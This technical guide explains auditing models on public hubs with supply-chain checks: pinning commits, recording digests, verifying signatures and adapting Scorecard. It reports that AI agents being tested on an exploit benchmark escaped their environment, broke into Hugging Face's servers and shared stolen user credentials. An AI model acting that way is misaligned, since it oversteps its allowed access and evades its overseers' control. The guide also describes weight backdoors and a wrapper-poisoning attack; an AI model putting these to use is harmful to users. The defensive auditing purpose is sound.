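# Auditing pretrained AI models on public hubs with software supply-chain checks

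## What software supply-chain checks measure, and what a model repository contains

A software supply chain is the route code takes from the people who write it to the machines that run it. One person writes the code, ideally another reviews it, a build process turns it into a runnable program, and a registry or website distributes it to users. An attacker can slip in a change at any of these points, and supply-chain checks aim to make this harder to do or easier to detect. Two of the best-known sets of checks come from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Scorecard is a tool that rates how a project runs its source repository. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that defines graded levels of assurance about how software was produced.

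Pretrained AI models reach their users by a similar route. A company or hobbyist trains a model and uploads it to a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. Strangers then run it on their own machines or build it into products. An organization that already applies Scorecard and SLSA to its software will reasonably want to apply them to its models too, and some of the checks carry over almost unchanged. But the checks were developed for source code, which people write and can read. A model consists mainly of its weights, often billions of numbers that determine what it does. These numbers are learned in training rather than written by a person, and no reviewer can read them the way a programmer reads code.

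### The files in a model repository

On Hugging Face, the largest of the hubs, each model lives in its own repository. The repository runs on git, the version-control system behind most open-source software, so it has commits, branches and a history much as a code project does. The contents vary with the type of model. For a language model they usually look like this:

| Part | Usual files | What it does | Can a person review it? |
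|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | `model.safetensors`, often in numbered pieces, or a `.gguf` file | Holds the learned numbers | No |
| Configuration | `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | Gives the model's dimensions and default settings, so that software can arrange the weights correctly | Yes |
| Tokenizer | `tokenizer.json`, `tokenizer_config.json` | Cuts text into the numbered fragments (tokens) that the model takes as input | Yes, though the vocabulary may run past 100,000 entries |
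| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in another file | Wraps a conversation in the markers that the model learned in training | Yes |
| Scripts (optional) | `modeling_*.py` and similar | Supplies Python code for designs that the standard libraries do not support | Yes |
| Model card | `README.md` | Describes the model in the publisher's words: purpose, licence, training data, test results | Yes, as testimony |
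| Commit history | git's own records | Lists who changed which file and when | Yes for text files; for weights, only the fact of a change |

Weights take up nearly all of the repository's space. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each fills 16 gigabytes, while the other files together seldom exceed a few tens of megabytes. Those small files still matter because some of them are programs. Software executes or interprets the scripts and the chat template when it loads or runs the model, and some older weight formats can also contain instructions. All of this is loader code, which an auditor can read. GGUF, a common format for models that people run locally, stores the readable settings and chat template in the same file as the unreadable weights.

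Most software checks depend on the commit history. Git handles very large files poorly, so the hub stores the weights separately and puts a short text pointer in the git history. The pointer records the file's size and its digest, a short cryptographic fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. When a publisher replaces the weights, the new digest in the history proves that the file changed, but it doesn't show whether the publisher fixed a rounding error or trained in harmful behavior.

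### The hub and its owner

By September 2026, Hugging Face had more than 18 million users and hosted over 3 million models, about 500,000 datasets and a million applications (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Hugging Face (2026) reported in the spring that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. An auditor who picks a rarely downloaded model may well be the first outsider to examine it closely.

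The same review found that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17 percent before 2022 to 39 percent in 2025. Individuals and small groups among them mostly adapt and redistribute models that others trained, or quantize them, which means converting the weights to lower-precision numbers so that the model is smaller and cheaper to run. The publisher named on a repository is therefore often not whoever trained the model.

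The chipmaker Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which runs the hub, for $12.93 billion, but the sale has not closed. In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (cited in Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). On 4 December, the companies were still aiming to close in the first half of 2027 and needed regulators' clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

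This matters to an audit because the hub's operator, which stores the files, runs the accounts and serves the downloads, is one of the parties an auditor has to trust. Huang says Nvidia is also the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, with more than 500 models there. He promises that the platform will stay open to every model builder, and nothing suggests otherwise. Still, after a sale, anyone auditing an Nvidia model would rely on one company as both publisher and host, and so would have more reason to want evidence that does not depend on the host.

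### How Scorecard works

Scorecard takes the address of a source repository on GitHub or GitLab and runs a list of automated checks against it. Each check returns a score from 0 to 10, or a question mark where it finds nothing to judge. OpenSSF lists nineteen checks, one of them experimental, and gives each a risk level from low to critical; an average weighted by risk then yields one overall number. Some examples:

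- **Code-Review** (high risk): whether the project reviews code before merging it.
- **Branch-Protection** (high): whether settings on the hosting platform restrict how changes get into the main and release branches.
- **Binary-Artifacts** (high): whether the repository is free of compiled files that somebody has checked in.
- **Signed-Releases** (high): whether the project puts cryptographic signatures on what it publishes.
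- **Pinned-Dependencies** (medium): whether the project fixes the outside packages it uses to exact versions.
- **Maintained** (high): whether the project is at least 90 days old and still active.

Nearly all of Scorecard's checks concern how a project is run. Scorecard does not look for malicious code. A project earns points on the Fuzzing check for using tools that feed a program many odd inputs, and on the SAST check for using tools that scan source code for flaws, regardless of what those tools find. The Vulnerabilities check comes closest to examining the software's content, since it looks up known, unfixed flaws in a public database.

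Scorecard also has to infer conduct from traces. OpenSSF's documentation includes a sample run on a small test repository, apparently from an older version, since it has only sixteen checks. The Code-Review check returned 10 out of 10 because the default branch had protection enabled. In the same run, the CI-Tests check returned a question mark because Scorecard had found no pull request, which is how reviewed changes are usually submitted. The repository therefore got full marks for review because of a setting, with no sign that anybody had reviewed anything. Current versions may grade the case differently, but the checks are still heuristics, and an auditor should read the reason next to a score before relying on it.

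OpenSSF describes every step of Scorecard as opinionated, from the choice of checks to the weight each carries. It warns of false positives and false negatives and notes that many different patterns of behaviour can produce the same aggregate score. It does not intend Scorecard as a definitive report or as a set of requirements that every project should meet.

### How SLSA works

Scorecard evaluates a project, whereas SLSA applies to individual artifacts. An artifact is any fixed file or set of files that somebody distributes. SLSA's central document is provenance, a record of who or what produced an artifact, by what process and from what inputs. Provenance is one kind of attestation, which is an authenticated statement about an artifact. An ordinary signature on a file shows only that the holder of a certain key signed it, so the signer and verifier must agree separately on what the signature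 means. An attestation states that meaning explicitly, and its signature shows who made the statement.

SLSA version 1.2 divides its levels into two tracks. The Build track grades the evidence about how an artifact was built from its inputs. The Source track, new in this version, grades the evidence about how a revision of the source code was created.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
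| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists | Catches honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |
| Source L1 | The project uses version control | Users can name the exact revision they mean |
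| Source L2 | The platform preserves the history and issues provenance for each revision | Rewritten history and false attribution |
| Source L3 | The platform continuously enforces the project's own technical rules | Changes that skip those rules |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | An insider acting alone |

The levels of the Build track differ in who writes the provenance record and who could falsify it. At L1, a developer could type the provenance by hand, and forging it is trivial according to the specification. At L2, a hosted service generates the record, so forging it requires an attack, though the attack may be easy. At L3, forging it requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond the capabilities of most adversaries. The 2020 SolarWinds compromise shows why build security matters. Attackers got into the company's build platform and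 inserted malicious behaviour during each build, where source code reviewers would not have seen it.

Scorecard's own releases make a convenient worked example, because OpenSSF publishes provenance for them. Suppose a contributor changes one line of Scorecard's code.

1. The contributor proposes the change as a git commit. A reviewer sees the old line beside the new one and approves it. At Source L4 the hosting platform would refuse the change unless two trusted people stood behind it.
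2. A maintainer tags the resulting revision with a version number. A hosted build service fetches that revision and compiles it into a zip file.
3. The build service writes the provenance, which contains the digest of the zip file, the repository and tag that it came from, and the identity of the builder. It signs this record with a key that the project's own build steps cannot reach.
4. A user downloads the zip file along with the provenance, a file with the name `attestation.intoto.jsonl`.
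5. The user runs a small program, `slsa-verifier`, and supplies the repository and tag that the release ought to have come from. The program checks the signature, recomputes the digest of the zip file, and compares the recorded source with the expected one.

If an attacker swaps the zip file on the download page, the digests don't match. If the attacker also edits the provenance to match the new file, the signature check fails. An attacker might instead copy the project, add malicious code to the copy and build it on the same trusted service. That build gets genuine, validly signed provenance, so an auditor can detect the attack only by comparing the recorded repository with the expected one. For this reason, SLSA recommends comparing the builder, source repository, build type and external parameters with values known in advance.

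If the changed line was itself malicious and the reviewer missed it, the change passes every step. The verifier correctly reports success, because the zip file did come from the approved revision. SLSA lists tricking a reviewer, colluding with one, and approving changes without reading them as threats it does not currently address.

### What both tools take for granted

In the worked example, people review source code, but users mostly run a compiled program that hardly anyone could read. The review helps those users only if the program was built from the reviewed code. SLSA's stated purpose is to increase trust that analysis and review of the source still apply to the binary after build and distribution. Scorecard provides evidence from earlier in the process, about whether a project seems to review its code and whether an outsider could bypass that review.

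SLSA assumes that the supply chain begins with source, which it defines as an "artifact that was directly authored or reviewed by persons, without modification". One of its guiding principles is "Trust code, not individuals", on the grounds that code is static and can be analyzed, while individuals make mistakes, lose control of their passwords and sometimes act in bad faith. A user who can trace a program back to its code no longer has to trust everyone with permission to upload to a package registry.

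The specification also states what SLSA does not cover. A SLSA level does not measure code quality. It also does not cover dependencies, the other packages that went into the build, so a program at Build L3 may contain a library at L0. And SLSA "does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software". The specification's example is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware product that was itself malicious. Perfect provenance would have shown only that SpySheriff came from its makers. SLSA helps indirectly with open-source software, because a malicious producer who has to build from public code must put the malicious code where other people can find it. According to the specification, SLSA offers no solution to malicious producers of closed-source software.

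### Where weights fall outside the scheme

SLSA can apply to models. Its definition of an artifact covers any fixed blob of data, and a weight file has a digest like any other file. One can even treat training as a build that takes training code, data and often an earlier model as inputs and produces weights. The difficulty arises when an auditor traces that chain back to its start to find what people reviewed.

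For an ordinary program, the chain ends at source code, which specifies what the program will do. If the program sends passwords to a server in another country, some line of the source makes it do so. For a model, the chain ends at a training script and a body of data, neither of which specifies behaviour in this way. People wrote the script and can review it, but it describes a procedure for adjusting numbers in response to examples, so the same script can produce a harmless assistant from one dataset and a sabotaged one from another. The data come closer to determining behaviour, but nobody reads such a large training set from end to end, and anyone who did would still have to guess what the model had learned from it.

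The software industry can manage with unreadable compiled programs because they are translated from source code that people wrote, and the compiler is meant to preserve what that code says. Model weights are not a translation of anything readable. Much open-source code also gets no serious review, which low Code-Review scores are meant to show, but it can still be reviewed. A worried user can hire someone to read it, and after an incident an investigator can find the responsible line. Weights have no equivalent lines for a user or investigator to look for.

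SLSA has a provision for changes that reviewers cannot read. Its example is a contributor who alters an image file to carry a malicious message, while the reviewer sees only a jumble of changed bytes. SLSA proposes that the review system display the image so that the reviewer can judge it by eye. No comparable display exists for a weight file. A reviewer can compare two versions number by number and see which numbers changed and by how much, but still have no idea how the model will now answer a given question. For binaries, the specification also suggests showing the reviewer their provenance, which for a model means going back to the training script and the data.

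Suppose a publisher wants a coding assistant to write insecure code whenever a certain company's name appears in the request. In conventional software, this would take a short conditional statement that any competent reviewer would question. In a model, the publisher can use training examples to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The commit that delivers it looks like any other update to the weights. Two maintainers could approve the commit in good faith and a trusted platform could sign it, and the records of the approvals and the signature would all be accurate.

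Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, as they can with open-source software. But for guarding against a malicious producer, the model is closer to closed-source software, because publishing it does not put the producer's intentions into a text that others can inspect.

### Four claims that an audit can test

Whether a model is safe to use is too broad a question for any of these tools to answer, so it helps to break it into four narrower claims, each with its own kind of evidence.

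| Claim | What the auditor wants to know | Usual evidence for software | Position for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who published this? | A signature or account that belongs to a known publisher | Much the same |
| Integrity | Are these exactly the files that the publisher released? | Matching digests | The same |
| Build history | What process and what inputs produced it? | Signed provenance from a build platform | The same format can serve, but the inputs include training data and often another model |
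| Behaviour | What does it do when it runs? | Review of the source, plus testing | No reviewable source, so the evidence has to come from the weights themselves |

The claims about a model's origin and integrity can be true even when the claim about its behaviour is false. For example, a publisher who deliberately planted a backdoor could still sign the model, publish correct digests and release an honest record of the training run. Conversely, an anonymous copy with no signature or history may behave perfectly well, but its user has no documentation to support that conclusion.

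In software, the claims also support one another, and people who come to models from software security may not notice how much they rely on this. A sound build history ties the program to its source, and a review of the source is evidence about behaviour, so checking the first three claims also provides some evidence for the fourth. With weights, the link between source review and behaviour is missing. Good evidence of identity is still useful, because a publisher with a reputation or a legal department has more to lose, but relying on it means trusting an organization, which SLSA's principle about code and individuals was meant to make less necessary.

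In practice, auditors have to check integrity first, even though it is the least informative of the four. This is because a signature, training record or test result applies only to particular bytes, and a repository's contents can change from one day to the next.

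## Fixing the exact files and verifying who published them

An audit of a downloaded model begins with five steps, in this order:

1. Confirm that the hub account belongs to the publisher the auditor has in mind.
2. Pin the download to one exact commit.
3. Record a digest of every file.
4. Look for a signature over those files.
5. Verify the signature against an identity that the auditor chose beforehand.

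An auditor can carry out the first three for any model on a git-based hub. The last two depend on whether the publisher signed anything. The order matters because an auditor who pins files before checking the account may pin an impostor's files.

### Confirming the account

A model's address on Hugging Face has two parts, an account name and a repository name, as in `example-lab/summarizer`. Anyone can open an account and copy another repository's name, model card and files, so only the account name in the address distinguishes the publisher from an imitator.

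In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, copying its model card almost word for word, and contained a script that fetched data-stealing malware onto Windows machines. By the time Hugging Face removed it, the repository had passed 200,000 downloads and appeared among the hub's top trending repositories. Popularity is therefore poor evidence of who published a repository, and a script can also inflate a download count.

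*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a cruder fake, found on 30 March 2026. The repository, `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model`, posed as Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Instead of model weights, it held only a 10.2-kilobyte file that gave an attacker remote access to any machine that loaded it. People downloaded it 108 times in three days. None of the hub's scanners had flagged it; each either reported no issue or still had the file in its queue. An auditor could still have rejected it from the repository page alone, because the account name had no connection to Alibaba and even the smallest real Qwen2 model takes up about a gigabyte.

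To avoid both fakes, an auditor should start from the publisher's own website or paper, follow its link to the hub, and copy the account name from there. Look-alike accounts depend on users who search the hub for a model's name and pick a popular result.

A correct name can also change hands. A script that loads `example-lab/summarizer` fetches files from whoever holds the name `example-lab` when it runs. If the lab closes or renames its account and the hub lets somebody else register the old name, every script and tutorial that uses that name will point to the new owner's files. Checking the name can't catch this because the name hasn't changed.

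### Pinning the commit and recording the digests

If a user doesn't specify a version, Hugging Face's tools download the latest commit on the main branch. The branch moves forward with every new commit, so the same line of code can fetch different weights on different days. Publishers use tags for version numbers, but a repository's owner can delete a tag and create it again on another commit. An auditor's approval of "version 1.2" could therefore end up covering files the auditor never checked, such as a GGUF file with an altered chat template.

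A commit identifier doesn't have this problem, because git computes it from the commit's contents. These include the list of files and the pointers to the weights, so any change to the weights produces a new identifier. In Hugging Face's Python libraries the user passes the identifier as the `revision`:

```
AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/summarizer",
                          revision="<full commit identifier>")
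```

Pinning a model to a specific commit is the same practice that Scorecard's Pinned-Dependencies check tests for in software. It also removes most of the danger from reused account names. If someone else takes over `example-lab` and their repository lacks the pinned commit, the download fails. If they have copied the original repository's history, the pinned commit retrieves the original files.

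Two gaps remain. A model's configuration can refer to scripts in a different repository, and those scripts need to be pinned separately. The user's software also normally relies on the hub to send the correct files for the commit.

The auditor therefore also records digests by running a standard tool such as `sha256sum` on every file, including the small ones, straight after the download. For the weights, the result should equal the digest in the hub's pointer. A match shows only that the download agrees with the hub's current records, and it would still occur if somebody had altered both the weights and the pointer beforehand. Anyone can later recompute the digests on the machine that runs the model, or on an internal copy that has lost its git history. After a security incident, the recorded digests can be used to check what the hub served without relying on the hub's own account.

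### How model signing works

A digest identifies files, but it doesn't connect them to a publisher. Model signing makes that connection. OpenSSF has a common format for it, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present as a single signature for a whole model. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, explains the process in more detail in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025):

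1. **Digests.** The signing tool computes a digest for each file in the model's directory. Separate digests let the tool process many files at once. They also let a user who needs only one of several weight formats check just that one.
2. **Manifest.** The tool lists the file names and digests in a fixed form, so that the same files always produce the same list. It can also compute one overall digest, which other documents, such as SLSA provenance, can use to refer to the model.
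3. **Signature.** The publisher's private key signs the manifest. The signature then covers everything on the list, which can include the tokenizer and templates as well as the weights.
4. **Bundle.** The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.

Publishers can sign with an ordinary key or with a certificate, which links a key to a named organization. Either way, they have to guard a private key for as long as they use it, because anyone who steals it can sign anything with it.

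Keyless signing avoids the long-lived key. *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works with Sigstore, an open-source signing project. The publisher, or the automated workflow that trains the model, proves its identity through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties the signature to this identity and is valid only long enough to sign one model. The tool signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record of signing events. The publisher uploads the certificate with proof that the log contains the entry, so users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

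An insider with access to the right login can still sign a model as the company, but the signature leaves a public entry in the log, which the company can discover if somebody there is watching for entries under its name. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents a rogue insider from doing this is therefore too strong. Google, which helped develop the signing library, says the log also stops an attacker from quietly showing one user a different signed model from the one everyone else sees.

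To verify a keyless signature, the auditor runs a command like this:

```
model_signing verify <model directory> \
  --signature <signature file> \
  --identity <expected signer> \
  --identity_provider <service that confirms the signer's identity>
```

The program checks the signature, recomputes the digests of the files on disk and compares each one with the manifest. Verification fails if any digest does not match.

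The auditor needs to check a keyless signature against the expected signer, because anyone with a suitable login can produce a valid one. The people behind `Open-OSS` could have done so too. The auditor therefore needs to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the repository under audit, such as the publisher's website, a contract or an earlier release. For the same reason, users of `slsa-verifier` had to supply the expected source repository.

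Nvidia provides the largest working example. According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, since March 2025. Signed models carry a badge, and users can also verify the signatures themselves. Nvidia's instructions tell them to download the model, the signature and the public certificate from NGC. An attacker in control of NGC could replace all three, so an auditor should obtain the certificate once, confirm it through another channel, and keep that copy for later checks.

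### Signed commits and signatures made by the hub

Hugging Face also supports an older mechanism, in which publishers sign individual git commits. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, point out that these signatures authenticate only changes to a model, and that signed commits may be mixed with unsigned ones. A commit identifier does cover the whole snapshot, so a signature on the latest commit fixes every file in it. But someone who signs a correction to the README isn't really vouching for weights that a colleague uploaded a month earlier in an unsigned commit. An OMS signer, by contrast, signs a list of files as one release.

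Users also couldn't verify signed commits independently. At the time of the study, Hugging Face didn't share publishers' public keys and showed only whether its own check had succeeded. The researchers asked for access to the keys, but Hugging Face's engineers declined.

Few people used the feature. Schorlemmer and colleagues examined packages with at least five versions on four public registries. These are their figures for 2023:

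| Registry | What it distributes | Signed | Valid, among those signed | Position on signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% | Mandatory |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% | Optional, with a dedicated tool |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% | Discouraged, then withdrawn in May 2023 |
| Hugging Face | Models | 0.1% | 23.9% | No stated policy |

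On Hugging Face, publishers signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and the hub's website marked only 296 of those signatures as verified. The researchers didn't have the keys, so they couldn't find out why the others failed. The failures may be due to mishandled keys rather than forgery.

The comparison suggests that a registry's rules affect signing far more than publishers' awareness of the danger does. The SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing rates, while Maven's requirement produced near-universal signing. Outside Maven, packages with one signed version were about 40 times more likely than average to have later versions signed, which suggests that the main obstacle is signing for the first time. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing about a publisher's honesty from a missing signature from that period. The counts predate OMS, so they can't show how many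 publishers sign whole models today.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, signs each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Publishers don't have to change how they work. The hub checks the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check with the command-line tool.

OpenSSF argues that users of such a hub no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. They still have to know which account is Meta's, because a look-alike account would receive valid signatures under its own name. A more basic problem, which Schorlemmer and colleagues explain, is that when a registry signs a package, users can't detect malicious changes made while the registry is handling it. Users have a way to detect those changes if the publisher signs the package before uploading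 it.

Publishers can add an OMS signature to a model on Hugging Face without waiting for the hub to support signing, because the signature is a separate file that they can upload next to the model. An auditor should look for a signature in the repository, often named `model.sig`, and in the publisher's release notes.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Users' dependence on the hub became a practical concern in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills at the time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models write exploits for known security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped their test environment and went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions.

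OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of the hub's production dataset servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent also found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access to the platform, and shared the credentials with other agents.

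Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host there). It published a fuller technical report on 27 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the confirmed access to datasets was limited to five that held solutions to security benchmarks. The intruders gained write access to the company's software supply chain, but its review found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes. The published packages and container images still matched their expected digests.

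Hugging Face and OpenAI were both parties to the incident, although OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Hugging Face could verify that its own packages were unaltered because it had expected digests to compare them with. A user who had recorded a model's digests before 9 July, when the intrusion began, could have checked that model the same way without relying on Hugging Face's statement.

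Had the intruders wanted to alter a popular model, each safeguard would have helped in different circumstances:

| What the attacker controls | Commit pin | Digests recorded earlier | Signature made by the hub | Signature made by the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen write token for the publisher's account | Keeps the old version | Reveal any change | No help: the hub signs the attacker's upload | Attacker can't produce one |
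| The hub's stored files | Helps only if the user recomputes the hashes | Reveal any change | Reveals a change if the signing system is still secure | Reveals any change |
| The hub's files and its signing system | Same | Reveal any change | No help | Reveals any change |
| The publisher's signing key and hub account | Keeps the old version | Reveal any change | No help | No help |

Recorded digests do well in every row, but only for someone who already has a good copy. A first-time user has nothing to compare the files with, but a publisher's signature lets them check who published the files, which the other safeguards can't do. But the publisher has to keep the signing key or login outside the hub. If the publisher signs with a hub account as its identity, as in Kaggle's prototype, an attacker who can impersonate that account can sign as well.

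CoSAI goes further and says that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model. This is right for altered files, provided that users verify the publisher's signature themselves. But a compromised hub can still delete the signature, so that the model looks like one of the many that were never signed, or serve an older version that has known flaws and a valid signature. To detect either, the auditor has to know in advance that the publisher signs its models and which version to expect.

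### Signatures that cover too little

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. Organizations often verify a model's weights but treat its small text files as ordinary settings that anyone may edit. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests what an attacker can do when those text files are not verified.

The attack left the model unchanged but modified its wrapper (the template and script that prepare the prompt and process the answer) and a metadata file that the wrapper reads. The wrapper contained a hidden marker. The metadata held two short codes, one derived from the marker with a secret key and the other from the wrapper's text. When both codes matched, the wrapper altered the model's answer. In the main tests, it added a harmless banner. Neither file revealed the attack on its own, so a scanner that checked one file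 at a time was likely to miss it.

Arif and colleagues ran this on fifteen models, and their main results cover five of them. Without any defence, the altered output appeared in 91 to 100 percent of cases. When a signature covered the weights and packages but left out the wrapper and metadata, the altered output still appeared in 75 to 82 percent. This drop shouldn't count in favour of partial signing, because a signature that leaves out the altered files can't stop them from running. The researchers attribute the lower rates to how programs rendered, parsed or filtered the answers.

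The attack is more elaborate than most attackers would need, and it works only if the victim runs the attacker's wrapper and has the secret key on their system. Signature coverage matters even without this attack, because an unsigned template is open to much simpler changes. If the signature covers the complete bundle, nobody but the signer can alter the wrapper or metadata without invalidating the signature. However, a malicious developer who signs the bundle can still include the attack from the start.

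The auditor should check that every file listed in the manifest matches its entry, and that every file the software will load is listed. Without the second check, an attacker could leave the signed files untouched and add a new template or script unnoticed. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject models with components missing from the manifest, and a user can apply the same rule locally.

### Signatures that nobody checks

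Even a complete signature gives no protection until a program verifies it. In many organizations, an automated system downloads the model again each time it starts a new server, long after the audit has ended. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of machines. When KServe fetches a model from a hub or cloud storage, it typically follows a reference that can change and doesn't check the downloaded files against anything. The platform approves the reference before the download begins, but this doesn't help much because somebody can change what the reference points to in between.

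Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, has proposed that the component that downloads the model should also verify it. An operator could specify an expected digest, an OMS signature from a particular signer, or both. In strict mode, the server does not start if verification fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash in the verification program. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature. A milder mode issues a warning and starts the server anyway, but Kliukovkin recommends it only as a temporary step during migration. The policy also specifies the model and, where possible, its version, so that an attacker can't substitute an older or different model from the same signer.

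Speed is the obvious objection, given how large models are. Kliukovkin measured the cost with test files the size of real models:

| Size of files | Plain download | Hashing during the download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190 seconds | 190 seconds | 204 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220 seconds | 2,220 seconds | 3,407 seconds |

Computing the digest while the file downloads adds almost no time. Computing it afterwards adds 53 percent for the larger files, because the machine has to read them from disk again. These times come from a single machine with nearby storage, so other systems will differ, but the comparison makes it hard to justify skipping the check to save time. The test didn't measure signature verification, which takes additional time that doesn't grow with the size of the model.

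As of July 2026 the KServe community was still reviewing the proposal, and Kliukovkin described enforcement at download as manual. A separate Sigstore tool can already verify OMS signatures before a server starts, but only if operators have labelled the server for checking, and it can't pin a digest. An auditor should therefore ask to see what happens when verification fails, for example by changing a byte in a test copy of the model and trying to deploy it, then repeating the test with the signature removed. If the server starts in either test, the production system isn't enforcing the signature.

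CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and ideally again just before loading it into memory. Kliukovkin's design checks the files once, and another program with access to the same storage could alter them afterwards.

### What a valid signature proves

When verification succeeds, the auditor knows that someone who controlled a particular key or login signed a list of digests, and that the files on disk match that list. If the key or login was secure, the signer was the expected publisher. This is good evidence for the identity and integrity claims, wherever the files came from.

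Signing protects a model only against later tampering. CoSAI advises publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its release. Nvidia signs just before publication, so its signature can't reveal tampering before that point. Even a signature made during training depends on the security of the training system. Google says signing lets users trust a model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised.

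The signer of a model may not have trained it. One of NVIDIA's example signed models in NGC is a 131-gigabyte package of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this package. To check whether the weights are the same as Meta's, an auditor would need digests or a signature from Meta, and even those wouldn't match if NVIDIA had converted the files.

Publishers can also issue signed attestations about a model, for example about its benchmark score or training data, but these may still be false. CoSAI expects users to stop trusting publishers who make false claims. This works reasonably well for benchmark scores, which other people can test, but badly for backdoors, which users may never discover.

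If a model has no signature, the auditor can still complete the first three steps. The audit record should state that the evidence of the publisher's identity is the hub account, which is only as secure as the publisher's passwords and access tokens and the hub's systems.

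## Applying repository-practice checks to a model repository

The safety of a hub account depends on how its owner manages it, including who can change files and whether anyone else reviews changes before they are published. OpenSSF built Scorecard to check for practices like these in software projects. Most of its checks also make sense for a model repository, but an auditor has to do them largely by hand.

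### Where Scorecard can run

OpenSSF supports Scorecard on GitHub, GitLab and private installations of either. It doesn't support Hugging Face, so an auditor can't get a score by giving the tool a model's hub address. On GitLab, three of the checks don't work and OpenSSF is still validating ten others. Scorecard also accepts package names from registries such as npm and PyPI, but uses them only to find the packages' GitHub repositories.

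An auditor can run some Scorecard checks by downloading the model repository and scanning the folder. *Support Binary-Artifacts check again for local repos* (spencerschrock, 2023) restored this option for Binary-Artifacts, which only reads files. Code-Review can't work this way because the downloaded folder doesn't include approvals, which the hosting platform keeps in its own records. Scanning a copy of the model uploaded to GitHub would be misleading, since Scorecard would report on the branch settings and reviewers of the auditor's copy.

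### Sorting the checks

The table sorts fourteen of Scorecard's checks by how well they transfer to a model repository.

| Group | Check | What Scorecard looks for | What an auditor can do for a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies as it stands | License | A licence file | Look for the file and compare it with the model card |
| | Security-Policy | A `SECURITY.md` file with contact details | Look for the same file |
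| | Binary-Artifacts | Compiled programs in the repository | Scan a local copy; the result says nothing about the weights |
| Has a counterpart on the hub | Branch-Protection | Settings that restrict changes to important branches | Ask the publisher who has write access |
| | Code-Review | Approvals on about the last 30 commits | Read the hub's commits and pull requests |
| | Maintained | Commits and replies over the past 90 days | Check the repository's age and whether the publisher answers questions |
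| | Contributors | Recent committers from several companies | See which accounts made the commits |
| | Token-Permissions | Automated workflows with no more access than they need | Ask which access tokens can change the model |
| | Signed-Releases | Signature files next to recent releases | Find the model's signature and verify it |
| Applies only to a linked code repository | Dangerous-Workflow | Automated workflows that could run an outsider's code | Scan the repository that trains or publishes the model |
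| | Pinned-Dependencies | Build inputs fixed by digest | Scan the same repository |
| Has no meaning for weights | SAST | Tools that scan source code for flaws | Nothing |
| | Fuzzing | Tools that feed a program odd inputs | Nothing |
| | Vulnerabilities | Known flaws in the code or its dependencies | Nothing |

Even the checks that apply directly need some interpretation. For the License check, OpenSSF awards six points for a licence file, three for keeping it in the top-level folder and one for a licence that the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative recognizes. Many publishers of open-weight models write their own licences and would lose the last point. Others name the licence only in the model card, where Scorecard's search for a file would miss it. A security policy written for code may leave users unsure whether to report a suspected backdoor, so an auditor should read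 the policy as well as confirm that it exists.

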